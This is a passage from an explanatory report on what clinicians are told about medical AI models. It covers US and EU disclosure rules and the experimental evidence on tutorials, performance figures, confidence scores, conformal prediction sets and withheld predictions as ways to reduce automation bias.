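The widest US requirement for model-level information came from a different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the electronic patient record systems that nearly all US hospitals use. Its HTI-1 rule required developers to disclose "source attributes", a set of facts about each predictive tool, by the end of 2024. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the disclosures were meant to let users judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

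The source attributes included the tool's output, intended use, uses outside its scope, and training and test data. None of them explained why the tool made a particular prediction. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to read a plain-language description on the screen, by clicking through to more detail or by following a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" The rule covered only tools that developers supplied as part of a certified record system, which left a large gap. For example, it did not require a hospital that built its own sepsis model to disclose anything.

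In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements, which it also called the "model card" requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

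ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, in late October 2026 and kept this cut, though it abandoned many of the others it had proposed. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the duty to support source attributes, users' ability to access and modify them, and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so in early December the old requirements are still formally in force.

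The agency's reasoning relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Even if accurate, these reports are weak evidence that the information has no value. A doctor on a night shift is unlikely to follow a link to a technical description, but the committee that decides whether to buy the model might study it closely. Developers also had a financial interest in ending the requirement. But a rule giving clinicians access to facts about a model does little for patients if nobody reads them, and ONC had no proof that the disclosures improved anyone's decisions.

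Developers may keep publishing source attributes, but hospitals that want them will have to rely on contracts and market pressure, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians had objected that this would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but that it is unclear whether ONC will propose new disclosures.

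### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that counts as a medical device is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as is required for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to give "deployers", such as hospitals, instructions that describe the system's intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and the data used to train and test it. Information that helps to explain an output is required only "where applicable". A maker could therefore comply without providing SHAP values if the hospital can interpret and use the output properly without them, but it would still have to state the system's accuracy.

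Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its relevant "capacities and limitations", notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. A doctor who sees only that lactate added 15 points to a patient's risk does not know the model's limitations, so a feature attribution alone cannot satisfy this article. The article does mention tools for interpreting output, and local explanations could be one of them.

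The information can still reach only the hospital's management, because Article 13 requires developers to give it to the hospital, not to each doctor. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require a hospital to display the model's error rate beside a patient's score.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, not the clinician, a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only to uses on a separate list in the Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. A sepsis model on a surgical ward is high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because its use is on that list, so the patients it assesses would generally have no right under Article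 86.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026. The existing Medical Device Regulation already requires instructions for use to cover a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks, although it was not written with machine learning in mind.

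### What each rule asks for

| Rule | Facts about the model | Information about one case | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on exempt software | Purpose, inputs, data, validation results, weak groups | Missing inputs, how the logic applied to the patient | Recommended, not binding |
| ONC source attributes | Purpose, limits of use, training and test data | None | End on 28 December |
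| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, risks, results for groups | Information to explain the output, where applicable | Not yet in force for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities and limitations | Help with interpreting the output | Not yet in force for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Covers listed uses, not medical devices as such |

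The American exemption depends most on the idea that a person can check a recommendation by looking at its basis, although the FDA reads "basis" broadly enough to include validation results. Article 86 depends on a similar idea, but it is meant to let people understand and challenge a decision, and an explanation can help them do that without making anyone's diagnosis more accurate. The source attributes came closest to requiring only model-level information. Once they end, a US hospital that buys a predictive tool with its record system will have less legal support for asking how the developers tested the tool.

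### How much makers publish and clinicians see

FDA summaries are the main public record of what makers have told the agency about their devices. The summaries of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 often lack the facts that a model card would contain.

| Fact in the public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients or samples in the study | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
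| Number of study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Any check for differences between groups of patients | 60 | 8.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 43 | 6.2% |
| Demographic details of the people studied | 31 | 4.5% |

The positive predictive value, which matters most after an alert, is missing from nearly 94% of the summaries. Some of these gaps are reasonable, since a device that only sharpens scans makes no diagnosis to check. Makers may also give customers a manual with more detail. But demographic details matter for almost any device that learns from patient data, and a hospital comparing products before buying may have only the public summary.

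There is much less evidence on what reaches the clinician. McNamara and colleagues recorded predictions and explanations on the screens of imaging products, but not error rates or warnings. The developers' reports to ONC suggest that few clinicians looked at source attributes, but this might be because the links were badly placed, badly written or unnecessary.

Interviews with clinicians and AI experts in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* support the first two possibilities. Participants expected clinicians to ignore or misunderstand even essential facts about a system if these were hard to find or poorly structured. They wanted the information inside the software and available at all times, as well as presentations, online courses and practice sessions. One clinician thought doctors would remember a presentation better if they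 could use the model the same day.

Participants also suggested statistical terms that doctors know from their training, such as false positives. But the pathologists in Google's study did not know what to do with sensitivity and positive predictive value. Developers might therefore do better to write on the sepsis model's label that three of every four alerts are false than to give a positive predictive value of 25%.

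## Whether knowing a model's limits changes how clinicians use it

Facts about a model help patients only if clinicians act on them, and the same is true of explanations of its predictions. A doctor may read on a model's label that three of every four sepsis alerts are false and still order antibiotics after every alert. Ideally, clinicians who know the facts would reject more of the model's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its right ones. Clinicians ask for this information and regulators recommend it, but few researchers have tested whether it has that effect.

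### A tutorial for radiologists

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) studied software for detecting lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be early cancer. The 20 participants, three of them trainees, came from seven Dutch hospitals. Each participant began with a tutorial that used three scans to show what the software did well, which harmless spots it marked and which nodules it missed. Half also answered four questions about the software's abilities and received feedback.

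Each radiologist then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the software's advice. The software marked nodules, classified each as benign or malignant and displayed its confidence. For half the radiologists, it also listed each nodule's size, solidity, edge and location as an explanation. Combining the two tutorials with the two displays gave four groups of five.

| What the researchers expected | What they found |
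|---|---|
| The tutorial would improve understanding | Average score rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11 |
| The tutorial would raise trust | No significant change |
| Questions and feedback would improve both further | No significant difference |
| Using the software would improve understanding | No significant change |
| Explanations would improve understanding and trust | No gain in understanding; trust fell |
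| Questions or explanations would make radiologists use the advice more | No significant difference |

With the software's advice, radiologists changed their nodule count in 27 of 140 assessments and their follow-up recommendation in 12. Correct follow-up recommendations rose from 94 to 100. Trust may have fallen in the group with explanations because some radiologists noticed that nodules with similar features received different cancer predictions. Their doubts could have been justified, but the lists of features did not show what the model had used, because two expert radiologists had written them by hand.

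The study can't show whether knowing the software's limits changes how radiologists use it, because every participant had a tutorial. With five people in each group, large differences could also go undetected. All the scans came from people with lung cancer, so becoming more suspicious was usually the right response. The software marked harmless spots on four of the seven scans, but Ewals and colleagues did not analyse whether radiologists accepted those marks.

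All the participants also saw performance figures as part of the confidence display. Even at the highest confidence level, only 38% of the nodules that the software called malignant were malignant. That is a strong reason for caution, but radiologists said such figures were difficult to interpret.

### Performance figures beside a diagnosis

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* directly compared performance figures with explanations. The 121 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who saw patients remotely. They judged from symptoms and a photograph whether a patient had strep throat. One group saw the AI's diagnosis and the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, next to the same figures for a rapid strep test. The others saw the diagnosis with either a feature attribution or similar cases.

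| Shown with the diagnosis | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients without strep referred for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance figures | 39 | 62% | 77% | 45% |
| Feature attribution | 39 | 60% | 65% | 51% |
| Similar cases | 43 | 62% | 90% | 40% |

In this table, only specificity differed significantly, and only between similar cases and feature attributions. Performance figures therefore did about as well as explanations. However, no group saw the AI's diagnosis alone, so any of the three additions might have had no effect.

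The AI was also right about every patient. Clinicians who doubted it because of the performance figures could only lose accuracy by acting on that doubt, so the study could not detect the main benefit such figures are supposed to have. The researchers had invented the figures for a mock-up, and each participant judged only four patients with AI help.

Before using the AI, all participants had judged four other patients with the Centor score, a familiar points score for strep throat. They reported less trust in the AI with performance figures than in the Centor score, but they agreed with the AI in 69% of cases and with the Centor score in 42%. A survey of their trust would have been a poor measure of how much they relied on each tool.

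### Teaching people when to rely on a model

An overall accuracy figure does not show which predictions to doubt. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to teach people when to rely on an AI system. They first recorded when people relied on the AI and when the opposite choice would have been better. A program then looked for groups of similar cases in which people should usually rely on the AI, or usually ignore it, and a language model described each group in words. In a tutorial, participants tried a case from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the group's description and advice on whether to rely on the AI.

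For a sepsis model, one lesson might be to discount high predictions for patients with liver disease. But Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering exam questions. They recruited these participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and did not seek out clinicians.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
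| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no tutorial | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after tutorial | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The tutorial raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on traffic lights but had no effect on exam questions. The researchers suggest there was little to teach on the exam questions because the AI was so much better at them than the participants. The AI's explanations also sometimes included expressions of uncertainty, which may already have helped people notice weak answers.

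Everyone in these experiments, including people who had no tutorial, first read a card much like a model card. The card for the traffic light task listed the AI's accuracy as 90% for photographs with more than five lights and 62% for those with one to four. People who read only this card did no better with the AI than alone. This suggests that a table of accuracy by category may not be enough, though the experiments had no group without the card for comparison.

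In an earlier version of the method, people had to work out the lessons themselves from examples. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) found that crowd workers improved when they drew the right lessons. The later paper reports that only half of them drew the right lessons, which is why the researchers started to provide written descriptions.

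### Doctors trained in AI

General training about AI does not reliably protect doctors from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. NEJM AI published the trial in 2026. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they chose. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

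Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The errors appeared in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it. The course covered language models in general, and doctors who knew which kinds of cases ChatGPT-4o tends to get wrong might have done better.

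Other evidence on training has similar gaps. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reports that general practitioners and internists scored higher on test cases when they used AI after a course on it, but the study cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the AI. *Implementation of AI in oncology* reports that most of the projects it reviewed gave users little or no formal training.

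Clinicians may not learn a model's limits from experience either. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians had trouble learning from patients' outcomes that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. The researchers had not told the physicians whether anyone had validated the system, and think the physicians probably assumed it was free of errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to absorb an AI system's bias, but its participants were not medical experts.

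A newer trial is more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the scores. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

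The trial did not test the two additions separately. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it could make doctors more careful in general but could not show them which three recommendations to doubt. The traffic light could show them this, so it probably accounts for most of the gain. However, it gives doctors a second opinion from other models rather than information about ChatGPT's weaknesses.

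### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the simplest way to show clinicians a model's limits in an individual case. It helps only if the model is right less often when its score is low, and if clinicians take the score into account. In Rezaeian and Asan's experiment on breast cancer, high scores led clinicians to rely on the system too much.

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related measure with 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians. Each clinician listened to recordings of 25 people, most of them hoarse patients, and chose one of seven categories for each person, such as a benign growth or possible cancer. One to two weeks later, they reviewed their answers with a card from an AI system. The system analysed each person's recordings separately and in combination, usually making seven readings in all,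 and the card showed how many of them agreed. If five of the seven readings indicated a benign growth, the agreement was 71%.

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, which implies that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the assessments. Hou and colleagues found no clear sign that clinicians were selective about which of the AI's answers they adopted.

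The agreement score may have been a poor warning because a model can make the same mistake in all seven readings. The researchers describe it as a measure of stability, not a calibrated probability. No group saw the card without the score, so the study does not show whether the score reduced the harm from wrong answers.

Designers can also display the uncertainty around a probability. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) showed Danish psychologists violin plots, which widen as a model's estimate becomes less certain. The psychologists said the plots helped them trust the model for low-risk screening, but also asked for continuing evaluation data. The study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

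### Prediction sets

A prediction set replaces a single answer with a list of answers that the model cannot rule out. The usual method, conformal prediction, determines how long the list must be by testing the model on patients whose diagnoses are known.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four possible causes of the fever, fast pulse and raised lactate of the man on the surgical ward: sepsis (40%), a normal reaction to surgery (35%), bleeding (17%) and a blood clot in the lung (8%). The hospital wants a set of causes that includes the true one for at least 90% of patients.

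1. It takes 99 earlier patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use to train the model.
2. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The score is high when the model considered the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.85.
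4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

The man's set therefore contains sepsis, bleeding, and a normal reaction to surgery. The hospital could choose a different level of coverage, the share of patients whose set contains the true diagnosis.

| Coverage | Cut-off score | Lowest probability listed | The man's set |
|---|---|---|---|
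| 80% | 0.75 | 25% | Sepsis, reaction to surgery |
| 90% | 0.85 | 15% | Sepsis, reaction to surgery, bleeding |
| 95% | 0.94 | 6% | All four |

Higher coverage requires longer lists, and a list of every possible disease doesn't help the doctor. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets an example set, {B, D} at 95% confidence, as a 95% probability that the disease is B or D. Strictly, the 95% is how often the method's sets include the true disease across many patients. Overall coverage of 90% could mean 95% for four-fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, who might all have kidney failure. Hospitals can calibrate each group separately if each has enough patients.

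The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble those in the calibration sample, so it can fail when a hospital starts to treat different people. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may lead clinicians to rely on calibration samples that are too small. The guarantee holds for samples of any size, but only on average over the samples a hospital might have drawn. For a target of 90%, one hospital's true coverage would usually lie between about 83% and 95% if it calibrated on 99 patients, and between about 74% and 99% if it calibrated on 19.

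Guaranteeing a limit on rare, serious errors takes even more data. The method in *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) could guarantee a 5% limit on severe errors in two of three imaging tasks, but it couldn't guarantee a 1% limit in any of them because there were too few severe cases. Even if a model makes no errors in testing, it takes about 300 cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

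A prediction set can include the right diagnosis even when the model's single answer is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which covers several cancer classification tasks, the set contained the right answer for 79.7% of the samples that the model had misclassified. For one patient with breast cancer, the set listed tumour types that differed in HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, suggesting that the patient needed another test.

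How clinicians use these sets is less clear. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that nobody has a clear account of how such sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) leaves a randomised trial with radiologists to future work. A doctor might use the man's set to check for bleeding, or stop looking after considering the three causes it lists, as radiologists may have done with GPT-4's ranked lists of five diagnoses.

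### Warnings about unfamiliar patients

A model may give a confident answer about a patient unlike anyone in its training data. To detect this, software can measure how far the patient's values are from those of the most similar training patients. It could display a warning if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training patients.

The doctor would learn from such a warning that the model's test results may not apply to her patient, but not whether the prediction is too high or too low. The warning would also depend on the recorded inputs. The man's lactate and pulse are common values, so the software would not flag him, even though salbutamol may have caused both.

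### When a model withholds its answer

In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Developers can program a system to withhold doubtful predictions and leave those decisions to the clinician. Many evaluations of this approach assume that clinicians decide these cases as they would have without AI.

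In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure and could have any combination of the three diseases in Jabbour's earlier trial of heat maps. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly assigned group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

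The results below cover only the conditions for which the software withheld its prediction or would have done so.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other diseases.

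Withholding predictions raised the share of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision support at work, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

The software in this study used the patients' known diagnoses to identify wrong predictions, which no hospital could do in practice. A real system would withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. If a sepsis model withheld its predictions for patients with liver disease, a doctor who took the missing prediction as reassurance could miss a treatable infection.

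A more specific message might help. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes language models that ask for missing information from those that pass the case to a clinician. A question about recent medication would be more useful to the doctor on the surgical ward than a message saying that the model defers to her. The paper also cites evidence that a model can be good at diagnosis but bad at recognising when to withhold a diagnosis.

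### A trial with four groups

There is much less evidence that knowing a model's limits improves decisions than there is on explanations. Dozens of studies have tested explanations, though many did not isolate the explanation's effect. The clinician experiments on tutorials, training and performance figures described here are few, and none compares how clinicians respond to wrong predictions with and without knowing the model's error rates. The case for giving clinicians model-level information therefore rests mainly on their requests for it and on the fact that explanations contain no error rates. Bjelogrlic and colleagues, who ran workshops on what people want from clinical AI, also call for randomised trials of whether greater transparency benefits patients.

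A trial could randomly assign clinicians to four groups that all see the same sepsis alerts. One group would also get a feature attribution with each alert, one would get facts about the model, one would get both, and one would get neither. The facts could come in a ten-minute tutorial and a short line beside each alert, such as "In patients with liver disease, 9 of 10 alerts here are false". The groups without these facts would get an equally long tutorial on using the software, so that extra time and attention could not explain a difference between the groups.

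The false alerts should include mistakes that each kind of information ought to expose.

| Patient | Why the alert is false | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Has liver disease | The disease raised the lactate, and the tutorial covers such patients | Facts about the model |
| Had a seizure just before the blood test | The seizure raised the lactate, and the tutorial does not mention seizures | Feature attribution |
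| Takes metformin | The drug raised the lactate, and the tutorial warns only about alerts that depend mainly on lactate | Both together |
| Has someone else's blood result in the record | A laboratory mix-up | Neither |

Clinicians who know the model's limits are using what they learned if they reject more false alerts only for patients with liver disease. If they also reject more correct alerts, they have merely become more suspicious of the model.

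In a study, clinicians should record a judgement before they see each alert. Researchers could then measure, as Küper and colleagues did with dermatologists, how often clinicians correct a wrong first answer after right advice and how often they keep a right answer after wrong advice. If a tutorial about the model has no effect, a short test of what clinicians know about the model would show whether they did not learn the material or learned it but did not use it.

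As in the trial with planted mistakes, detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of false alerts that clinicians follow takes about 290 judgements on each side of a comparison. Every participant counts towards both comparisons, one of clinicians with and without attributions and the other of clinicians with and without facts about the model. If each participant judges five false alerts, 116 clinicians would be enough, before allowing for similar answers from the same person. Testing whether attributions reduce errors by 10 points more when clinicians also know the facts would take four times as many clinicians. That is 464, about the number Jabbour's team recruited for its trial of heat maps.
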